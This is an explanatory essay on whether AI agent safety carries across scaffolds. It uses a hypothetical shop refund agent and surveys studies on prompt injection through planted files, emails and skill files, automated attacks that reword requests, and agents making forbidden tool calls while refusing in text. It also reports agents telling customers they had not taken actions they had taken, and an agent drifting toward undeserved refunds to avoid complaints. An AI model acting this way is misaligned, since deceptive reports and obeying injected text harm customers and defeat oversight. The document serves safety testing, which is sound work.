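But knowing a component's role is not enough to predict how it will fail. The *SIA* grader and the shop's judge have almost no failures in common, so tests of one would be a poor guide to the other. A category is useful mainly when findings about some members apply to the rest. *Functional kinds* (2015) reports that the functionalist approach to kinds has suffered from its association with laws, which many philosophers now consider a poor fit for psychology and biology. There is also no obvious law that holds for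 judges in general.

A role-based account may also handle broken parts poorly. A judge that approves everything contributes nothing to catching errors, so on a strict reading of the account it is no longer a judge. An engineer would want to call it a failed judge, and philosophers disagree about whether Cummins's account allows this.

The mixed view defines a component's kind by both its makeup and its role. This is the most useful view for safety, because failures depend on both. A model that is bad at comparing dates will request late refunds as a planner and approve them as a judge, but the flaw will do no harm in a summarizer that never compares dates. The drawback is that the mixed view can create too many kinds. If every change of wording in the instructions created a new kind, no test result would apply beyond the scaffold it came from. The mixed view therefore needs a way to tell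 which features of the surroundings matter.

### Testing whether memory is part of the mechanism

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed one such test, called mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). According to the test, a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if:

- the part lies within the system that performs the activity;
- some change to what the part does changes the activity;
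- some change to the activity changes what the part does.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich point out in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that a worm has no mechanism in general, but does have one for backing away from a touch. The shop must therefore first choose an activity, which here is deciding a refund request, from the customer's message to the payment or refusal.

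The notes pass the test. They are part of the system, and changing them changes the decision if the agent pays more often in replays with a certain note than in replays without it. The scaffold also loads a customer's notes when that customer writes in, but not while the agent is idle.

A record of the server's temperature would not be part of the mechanism that decides refunds, because editing it would not change any refund, even though the temperature rises whenever the agent is busy. The notes would also not be part of the mechanism in a new scaffold that showed them only to staff. The table and its text would be the same, but changing them would no longer affect the model's decision. Whether something is part of a mechanism therefore depends on how it is connected to the rest of the system.

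The best-known objection concerns the requirement to change the activity and see whether the part changes. In the theory of causation that Craver relied on, an experiment that changes one thing to test its effect on another must affect the second only through the first. But deciding a refund consists of steps such as loading the notes, so nobody can change the activity without directly changing some of its steps. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the test then implies either that mechanisms have no relevant parts or that being a part is a form of causation. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) argues that the conflict is only apparent, because one intervention can change a whole and its part together without either causing the other.

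Craver and two colleagues revised the test in 2021. They treat the activity as a process with a beginning and an end, and the experimenter intervenes only on particular stages. To apply the new version to the notes, the shop would:

1. start a conversation, delete the note and check whether the outcome changes;
2. insert the note directly and check whether a payment follows;
3. start a conversation normally and check that the scaffold loads the note in runs that end in payment;
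4. make sure that the notes in these experiments are of the same sort.

The last requirement rules out testing with notes the model would never write. A tester could plant a note reading "pay this customer whatever the record shows" and get many payments, but would learn nothing about the notes the model does write.

Craver and colleagues accept that their test misses some parts. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the removal has no visible effect. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, but pedaling doesn't change the bracket and nobody can propel the bicycle by adjusting it. The refund tool's password for the payment service is similar. The shop couldn't make payments without it, but conversations don't change it and the password alone never produces a payment.

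Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, further object that a part failing the revised test might still be a component, so the test can never exclude anything. They also construct a case in which a part passes every experiment without ever carrying an influence from beginning to end. Their case is abstract, but the refund agent could have the same problem.

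Suppose the shop's email scaffold loads the notes whatever the customer writes, and the notes affect the decision. Its chat scaffold loads them only when a customer asks for a refund, but a fixed script then decides. A tester who deletes and inserts notes in the email scaffold, then checks the loading in the chat scaffold, will find that the notes affect the decision and that the customer's request affects whether they are loaded. But the request doesn't affect the payment through the notes in either scaffold, so experimenters should run all the experiments in the same one.

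Baumgartner and Casini prefer a different definition, based on the smallest set of parts such that nothing can change the activity without also changing at least one of them, however many further causes investigators consider. This definition counts each kidney as a component, since each belongs to some such set. But confirming that a set qualifies takes an open-ended search for counterexamples, which makes the definition less practical for a team with a release deadline.

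### "Discovering Agents": the mouse and the cheese

Whether a part contributes to an activity is a separate question from whether the system pursues a goal. The difference matters because a goal-directed system may find a way around a safeguard that would stop a simple tool. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water completely, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

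Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its final position is *X*. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25.

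*D*, *X* and *U* are object-level variables, which take a value each time the mouse plays. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of *X* contains *p*, and the mechanism of *U* contains *q*. Pushing the mouse to the left once is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. Changing the ice in every round is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse can learn from earlier rounds.

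An algorithm then finds the causal arrows by holding all the variables fixed except two, varying one of the pair and checking whether the other responds. For the mouse, it finds arrows from the mechanisms of *X* and *U* to the decision rule, because the mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese.

The algorithm also has to distinguish what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. It calls an arrow between two mechanisms *terminal* if the response passes two checks:

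- The response continues when the variable at the start of the arrow no longer affects anything else.
- The response stops when the variable at the end of the arrow no longer affects anything else.

The arrow from the cheese passes both tests, because getting the cheese has no further effects to remove, and the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choice had no effect on its own position. The arrow from the ice fails, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

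Another algorithm turns the arrows into labels. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The result is one agent, the mouse, with decision *D* and utility *U*. A further algorithm turns the labels back into arrows.

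Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents always choose the best available action, given what the other agents do.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
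- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The paper describes the assumption about connected groups as the most restrictive. If a robot helps a human and shares the human's utility, the algorithm labels the two as one agent. The assumption of perfect choice looks even less realistic for language models, because they sample partly at random and make mistakes. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

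### Why a thermostat needs its designer

If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will still switch the heater on when the room gets cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

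The same reasoning applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. It will not change when its actions begin to have different effects, but training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

A later example in the paper shows why this matters for safety. In an earlier analysis, a content recommender counted as safe because it maximized clicks predicted by a model of the user, not real clicks. But if developers fitted that model to past clicks, people's reactions to recommendations still shape the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The original diagram didn't show where the user model came from.

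The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

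The thermometer can reasonably be labelled a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on the chosen set of variables, even though the thermometer itself hasn't changed.

A more serious case is actor-critic learning, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A full diagram shows both as agents. An apparently reasonable diagram that treats only the critic as an agent falsely implies that the system is not trying to influence its environment or reward. A coarser diagram that merges the actor and critic into one agent avoids this error. An analyst who drew the shop's planner as an agent and its judge as a fixed filter could make a similar error.

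### The refund model with and without feedback

Kenton and colleagues did not apply their test to language models, so applying it to the refund agent extends their work. The outcomes below are predictions.

Suppose the shop gives the agent a second tool, "charge", which takes money from a customer's card. Someone then swaps what the two tools do, so that "refund" takes money and "charge" pays it back.

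| Setup | Likely response | Agent by the test? |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model, which gets no information about the swap | Keeps requesting "refund" | No |
| One call, with the swap explained in the prompt | Requests "charge" | Depends on how the analyst treats the prompt |
| Model in its loop, with tool results that show what happened to the money | Switches after the first mistake | Yes, within the run |
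| Model with notes shared across all conversations, including complaints | Switches in later conversations | Yes, across runs |

The model that gets no information behaves like the thermostat. The prompt that explains the swap is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues accept that an experimenter can inform people of a change by telling them about it, and a prompt can do the same for a model with frozen weights. But an analyst could instead treat the prompt as an observation, in which case the model follows the same rule as before and only its input has changed.

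Their example of a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the rewards, has a similar structure. Its policy in each round is fixed before the reward arrives. When the analyst merges the rounds into one model, the policy responds to the rewards and the algorithm counts as an agent. Shared notes connect a language model's conversations in the same way. The refund agent's original notes would allow much less adaptation, because the model sees them only when the same customer returns.

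The test could also reveal what the system with shared notes is pursuing. The shop could simulate customers who complain when the agent correctly refuses a refund but say nothing when it wrongly pays one. If the agent gradually pays more refunds it doesn't owe, its utility is closer to "no complaints" than to "correct payments". Testing the model alone could not reveal this, because the model alone receives no complaints. The notes would also have changed kind, from a record of customers to a store of what the system has learned about achieving its goal, so emptying the table would undo that learning.

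The model in the first row could be harmful despite its "No." Its training process may well count as an agent, and the frozen weights can still steer toward whatever that process rewarded.

### Dividing agency and counting agents

The refund agent's agency is spread across its components. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. Here the goal comes from the instructions, the information about the situation from the order record and notes, the planning from the model, and the means to act from the refund tool. The scaffold connects these components. People divide agency in a similar way when a client sets a goal and asks an adviser for a plan.

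The shop could use the same weights as an adviser by having the model suggest refunds and a member of staff decide whether to give them. The system's agency would then include a person. But a model's kind may depend partly on its weights as well as its scaffold. Training could leave a capable planner with aims of its own, which might bias its plans even when someone else supplies the goal. Nobody knows whether strong general planning is possible without such aims.

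Counting agents is just as hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that accepts Claude's offer to speed up its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with GPT and Qwen models and a home assistant. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defense contractor's access point without permission. The Claudes might count as one agent because they share weights, or as eighteen because they have separate tasks and memories.

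Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes for counting AI systems. *Thin* identity connects each action to a responsible human. *Thick* identity picks out lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on something that will change its behavior in response. Thick identity is close to the definition of an agent in "Discovering Agents", since both depend on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. Both can also count separate models that share a goal as one unit.

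Their solution is a legal entity called an A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold money and computing power, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. They expect competition to favor A-corps whose managers share control only with AIs that have the same goals. This is a prediction, since A-corps do not yet exist, but under the proposal the rules around the models would set an agent's boundaries. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also focuses on the scaffold, because developers can enforce an identity there and measure which of its ingredients are active at a given moment.

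For a hazard analysis, the shop can count fifty simultaneous conversations with the same weights and scaffold as fifty runs of one planner. A flaw in that planner can affect all fifty, and a single fix can apply to them all.

### When a label can move to a new scaffold

Before reusing a label such as "reliable judge", the shop should write down which features of the old scaffold the label depended on. It should check the four differences Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe: what the component receives, what its output can do, what feedback it gets, and what the scaffold adds to its processing, such as memory or prompts to plan. It should also note which other parts caught the component's mistakes.

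If the weights or code are the same and nothing on the list has changed, the label carries over. If a change could affect the label, the shop should repeat the original test in the new scaffold. It should also repeat the test if it can't tell whether a change matters.

It takes less evidence to warn that a model may be unsafe in a new scaffold than to conclude that it is safe there. If a model obeyed hidden commands in one scaffold, its weights can produce that behavior, so it is prudent to expect it in other scaffolds until tests show otherwise. Good behavior may not carry over, because the old scaffold may have been acting as an antidote.

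| Label from the old scaffold | In the new scaffold |
|---|---|
| The model obeys commands hidden in text | Keep as a warning wherever the model reads text from outsiders |
| The permission check blocks late returns | Keep if the code and the record format are the same and every refund still passes through the check |
| The model is a reliable judge of refunds | Test again if the instructions or the types of proposal change |
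| A false note affects only one customer | Test again if conversations share notes |
| The system is not an agent | Test again after adding memory, feedback or tools |

This work falls mainly to whoever builds the new system. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe, other people can put a released model into scaffolds its developer never sees, so even safety training inside one scaffold may not carry over to the next. If the supplier updates the model, the builder also has to retest every label that depended on the weights, even if the scaffold has not changed.

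## How one model's safety changes across scaffolds

Retesting a model in every new scaffold takes time and money, and it would be unnecessary if safety depended only on the model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it mostly does not. For example, a phishing email looks like any other email that asks someone to click a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

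The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument also holds, but less strongly, for many accidents, biases and prompt injections. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it.

A moderate reply is that safety is *sometimes* a model property, because some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the system or its surroundings. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both allow for training models and for defenses outside the model.

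Each position implies something about moving one model between scaffolds, though neither includes a forecast about them. If safety depended entirely on the model, a model's rate of harmful behavior would be the same in every scaffold, and the safest model in one would be the safest in all of them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a result from one scaffold should be a poor predictor of the result in another, though we can't tell from their argument whether the model would become safer or less safe. The moderate view implies that only some safe behavior would carry over to a new scaffold. The same scaffold might also make one model safer and another less safe, in which case neither a model nor a scaffold could be given a safety score on its own.

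### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models from February 2026 the same questions, first directly and then through three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*: the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds.
- *Critic*: a second call to the same model reviews the answer for bias, flattery, errors and unsafe content, and the first call may then revise it once.
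- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A sycophancy set tests whether the model simply agrees with the user's stated opinions. The fourth benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. The first three are multiple choice, and a language model graded the fourth.

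Gringras preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Gringras then made some changes to the plan. The original sycophancy questions were actually factual questions about AI, so Gringras added a proper set in an addendum and kept the old one as a control. Gringras also added a sixth AI model and replaced the main statistical model.

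The analysis covered 60,112 scored answers. On average, 75.9% of answers were safe when the models answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat rates within two percentage points of each other as equivalent, and ReAct and the critic both met that standard when compared with direct answering. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Scaffold choice explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for benchmark choice.

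These averages make safety look much like a model property, with map-reduce as an exception. The results for individual models look very different.

| Model | Change under map-reduce, all benchmarks (points) | Change under map-reduce, sycophancy only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
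| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | No usable data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus much more likely to agree with the user and Llama 4 much less likely, a gap of 35.6 points on the same items. The average change across models was +0.4 points, so a developer who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce had no effect on sycophancy.

The 0.5% figure can mislead in the same way. A scaffold that raised one model's safety score by 20 points and lowered another's by 20 would have no average effect, so by itself it would explain none of the variation. The figure for benchmarks is larger partly because some benchmarks are harder, a difference that doesn't help a developer choose a scaffold. When the models answered directly, 90.8% of their BBQ answers were safe, compared with 33.8% on sycophancy.

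An average can also hide opposite effects within one benchmark. Some BBQ passages don't give enough information to answer the question, so the correct choice is that the answer can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy on these questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on questions whose passages contain the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions to look for bias probably made the models reluctant to name anyone, even when the passage made the answer clear.

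### The missing answer options

Much of the fall under map-reduce came from how the scaffold split the questions. For example, a question might describe a grandfather and a grandson, ask which was forgetful, and offer three answers: the grandfather, the grandson, or "cannot be determined". A worker might receive only "Which of the two was forgetful?" The final call receives the whole question again, but it has to match the workers' answers to options they were not given.

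Gringras recorded the input text of each call for 150 questions. Answer-option markers appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

Gringras tested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, using a variant of the map-reduce scaffold that gave every worker the answer options and an instruction to consider them. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under the variant, which recovered 91% of the loss. The variant recovered 66% of the loss for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Because the variant also added the instruction, the options alone may not account for all of the recovery.

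Two other experiments help rule out the extra reasoning and the extra calls as causes. When the models reasoned at length with the options in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, on questions where map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points. Gringras also built chains that made the same four calls with different instructions. With mild instructions, accuracy on BBQ changed by less than 4 points. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, it fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 points for Mistral, so the wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its architecture.

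So a lower score under map-reduce does not show that a model's values changed, because the workers were answering a different question. Anyone who uses such a pipeline still gets the bad answers. Even without a scaffold, the form of a question affects the score. In a separate experiment, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% when the models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, although the two forms also needed different scoring methods.

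Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the average fall under map-reduce to 5.6 points, so the main result does not depend on including it.

A more serious limit for anyone who builds agents is that the models in these benchmarks only produced answers for someone to read, and no answer led to an action. Their only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, and they used none of them in about three quarters of the ReAct runs. The refund agent could answer every BBQ question correctly and still pay refunds the shop does not owe.

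### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only reply in text, and in another it had tools for actions such as making wire transfers or changing grades. Fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as proceeding without a required approval.

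The five open models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, they made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. The scaffold was minimal, with no memory or planning. However, the versions of the requests used with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the models' abilities.

Command R 7B had the smallest gap, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions reduced the gap for all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

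A model can refuse a request in its text and attempt a forbidden tool call in the same response. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira gave GPT-5.2 instructions that encouraged it to use tools. It refused in its text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it also attempted a forbidden call. Someone who read only the text would have counted all 266 as safe.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same split in open models and tried to remove it by training them to refuse in text. In some models, the training carried over to tool calls without affecting harmless uses. Two others stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. Gringras also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who showed that safety training with human feedback did not prevent misalignment when models moved from chat to agentic settings.

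Conversely, a model without scaffolding can look safe only because it can't act. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, this was true of the agents without scaffolding, which completed at most 8% of their tasks. With full scaffolding, the best models completed up to 64%, and rates of unsafe action ranged from 7% to 33%.

### Adding search

Giving a model a search tool can also weaken its refusals, even if nobody has tampered with the documents it finds. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models working alone with the same models searching Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% alone and 68% with Wikipedia. With web search, it refused 55% or 82%, depending on the toolkit used to build the agent. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% alone to between 85% and 89% with search.

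In a follow-up with Llama 3.2-3B, fetching a single document caused most of the drop. More documents added little, and more accurate searches did not restore the refusals, so the volume of text and poor search results are unlikely explanations. But the agents also had new instructions to search and then answer, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these may have weakened the effect of the model's safety training. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the documents. A newer study of web search, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), found that the harmful content in such answers came from the model, not the page it had read.

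The models in the 2025 study were mostly small, and all are now old. Yu and colleagues claim that agents built on safety-trained models are often less safe than models deliberately modified not to refuse. Their results support this for some of the bias tests, but on harmful requests the modified models were generally still the least safe.

### Newer models in working agents

The largest changes appear in chemistry. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both alone and inside five research agents. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests in at least one of three tries. That rate rose to 72% inside the agent DrugAgent and stayed at 2% inside another agent, STELLA.

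Newer models held up better against plain requests. GPT-6-Luna was no more likely to comply inside any of the five agents than on its own. But Lee and colleagues also used an automated attack that rewrites each request based on the model's earlier replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna on its own and on 8% to 30% inside the agents. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. If the researchers had tested only plain requests, GPT-6-Luna would have seemed to refuse as reliably inside the agents as on its own.

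These figures have a wide margin of error because there were only 50 requests and the attack ran once. GPT-5.5 also judged every answer, including its own. But changes of 50 points or more are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

In a test of prompt injection, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, planted malicious instructions in the files, emails and web pages that a personal assistant reads. On the assistant framework OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. On two other frameworks, the rate for Sonnet was 45.8% and 48.6%. One of these, NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with extra controls on files and network traffic, yet attacks succeeded slightly more often there than on OpenClaw alone. Sonnet was the only model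 tested on more than one framework, so the results don't show whether the five models would rank the same way on the other two.

The most effective attack route also changed with the framework. On OpenClaw, Sonnet was most vulnerable to malicious skill files, which are stored instructions for particular tasks. On Nanobot, the third framework, it was most vulnerable to malicious emails. A team that tested on OpenClaw and then moved to Nanobot might focus its defenses on skill files when emails are the greater threat.

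How much a defense helps can also depend on the model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reports that hardening the gateway of one such platform cut the success rate of attacks on a weak model from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features. The same hardening could leave a strong model no safer, or make it less safe, because closing one route sent the leak through another.

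A similar contrast appears when users falsely tell a coding agent that its work is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that Grok-4.5 then damaged correct work in 27.3% of cases in one coding scaffold and 43.1% in another. GPT-5.6-Sol did so more often, but its rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in every scaffold.

### Five scaffolds for one bank

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the refund agent, a preregistered test of four open models in a simulated bank. Each model handled 156 cases in five scaffolds, with the same tools and the same rules on matters such as fee refunds and loan withdrawals. In the first scaffold, the pipeline, ordinary code looks up all the information in advance and the model makes one decision. In the second, the tool loop, the model can look things up itself. The other three each make one change to the tool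 loop. In one, the model must search for the bank's policy instead of having it in the prompt. In another, it sees a long customer history, and in the last, a second call to the same model reviews every action.

Huyut scored the actions the agents carried out, not what they wrote. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent took no forbidden action, sent no forbidden message and did not wrongly refuse a request.

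| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differ by only 4.8 points. But the Qwen model ranks first of the four models with a reviewer and last when it has to search for the policy, while deepseek-v4.1-flash hardly changes. The evidence that scaffolds affect the models differently is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07), and with 156 cases per cell the exact rankings are uncertain. Huyut also cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three coding scaffolds, so scaffolds don't always make a large difference.

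The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without causing more wrongful refusals. It didn't help with loan withdrawals, where the agent has to work out whether 14 days have passed. The agent got only 66.7% of those cases right with or without the reviewer, probably because the reviewer makes the same mistake with dates. A judge built on the refund planner's model would probably share this weakness, so the permission check should enforce the shop's 30-day limit.

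In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. Huyut treats this figure as exploratory because it relies on language-model judges and a human check. It is still a good reason for the shop to count wrong refunds from its payment log rather than from the conversations.

Developers can also look for scaffolds that improve safety. Gringras reports that Rosser and Foerster achieved a 79.4% improvement by searching for safer multi-agent scaffolds with an evolutionary method, which keeps and varies the best designs.

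### What a test of the model alone can support

Most of this evidence fits the view in *Boiling the Frog* (2026) that the safety of an agentic system is a property of a model working through a particular scaffold in a particular environment. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar position by thinking about misuse. But the model still matters a great deal. On OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.1 with Sonnet 4.6 prevented far more attacks than any change of framework did for Sonnet.

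Testing the model alone is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. Such tests can rule out a model that does badly and show that one model is far ahead of another, but they can't rank models whose scores are close. They can also reveal missing skills. The bank's models failed at date arithmetic in all five scaffolds, so a model that can't count days in a simple test will probably miscount them in the refund agent too, unless code does the counting.

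It can't show that the refund agent will rarely pay a wrong refund, and neither can an average over many models. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its orchestration changes.

The shop should run the same simulated conversations in the old and new scaffolds, with the exact model, instructions and tools it plans to use. Some of the simulated customers should argue or try to manipulate the agent. The shop should count wrong payments and wrongly denied refunds.

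Gringras calculated that 500 cases in each setup give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the safe rate from 90% to about 84%, so a few dozen conversations would not be enough. Using the same conversations in both setups somewhat reduces the number needed.

If the new scaffold is worse, the shop will know it has a problem but not which part to fix. Lee and colleagues could not say why DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 comply so often. DrugAgent's instructions, the added context, the repeated calls and the tools all changed at once, and separating their effects would take experiments that change one part at a time.

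## Adding and removing components to measure their effect

Finding out which part of DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 comply would require building several versions of it, each missing one part, and giving them all the same requests. Removing or disabling a component to measure its contribution is called an ablation. An experimenter can also start with the bare model and add components. With either method, the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on choices the experimenter makes before the first run.

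### What to count

A component can affect what the model requests without affecting what the shop pays. If the permission check already blocks every wrong request, deleting the notes might halve those requests and leave payments unchanged. The shop should judge safety by wrong payments, but the requests show what would happen if the check failed.

Benchmarks come with this choice already made. ASB, a collection of attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 5% to 28% of the attacks that ASB counts as successful include a refusal. ASB's rule is right for a tool that moves money, because a refusal doesn't reverse the transfer.

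Automatic scoring can also be wrong. The fixed rules that Gupta and colleagues used to spot forbidden tool calls wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. A component that merely makes an agent call more tools could therefore look slightly unsafe.

A fall in harm is ambiguous too, because the agent may have stopped working. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each attack on a web-browsing agent with a harmless version of the same task, and counted a failed attack as a defense only if the agent could complete the harmless version. The shop needs a similar control, such as the share of owed refunds that the agent still pays.

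### The baseline and the gap

Experiments that add components use the bare model as the baseline, and experiments that remove them use the complete system. If the baseline score is already the highest or lowest possible, the experiment can't detect some effects. For example, if the bare model refuses every harmful request, no added component can raise the refusal rate, so none can appear protective.

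It is also not always clear what the bare version should include. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) treats an agent with no tools as a single ordinary call to the model. That is reasonable if the loop exists only to call tools, but the refund agent would still have its notes without them. The shop is better off starting from the complete system, because that is what it will run.

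The experimenter also has to decide what, if anything, replaces a removed component. If the shop deletes a customer note, the prompt gets shorter and everything after the note moves up, and either change might affect the model. Substituting a bland note of the same length avoids both changes, but it tests whether the original note's content matters rather than whether having a note matters. A judge could be replaced with a weaker model or a rule that approves everything. A rule that rejects everything would give a very different estimate of what the judge contributes.

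### How many runs

Results also vary by chance from run to run. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.4 on the same 60 attack cases three times. The number of successful attacks was the same in all three runs for 16 of the 30 categories of attack, and it varied by at most one case in 27 of them. But the categories average only two cases each, and in a category of two, a difference of one case changes the success rate by 50 percentage points.

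Repeating a few cases many times is also no substitute for having more cases, since a model's answers to the same request tend to be alike. Gringras estimates that 500 cases per setup are enough to detect a fall of about six points, which is a better guide for each version in an ablation.

### One at a time or every combination

Changing one component at a time requires the fewest versions of the system, *k* + 1 for *k* components. A full factorial design tests every combination, which requires 2 to the power *k* versions. For two components, the four versions have neither component, only the first, only the second, or both. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes sets of these four versions for pairs of scaffold updates. The researchers chose the pairs before looking at any joint result, so they could not favor pairs that failed together.

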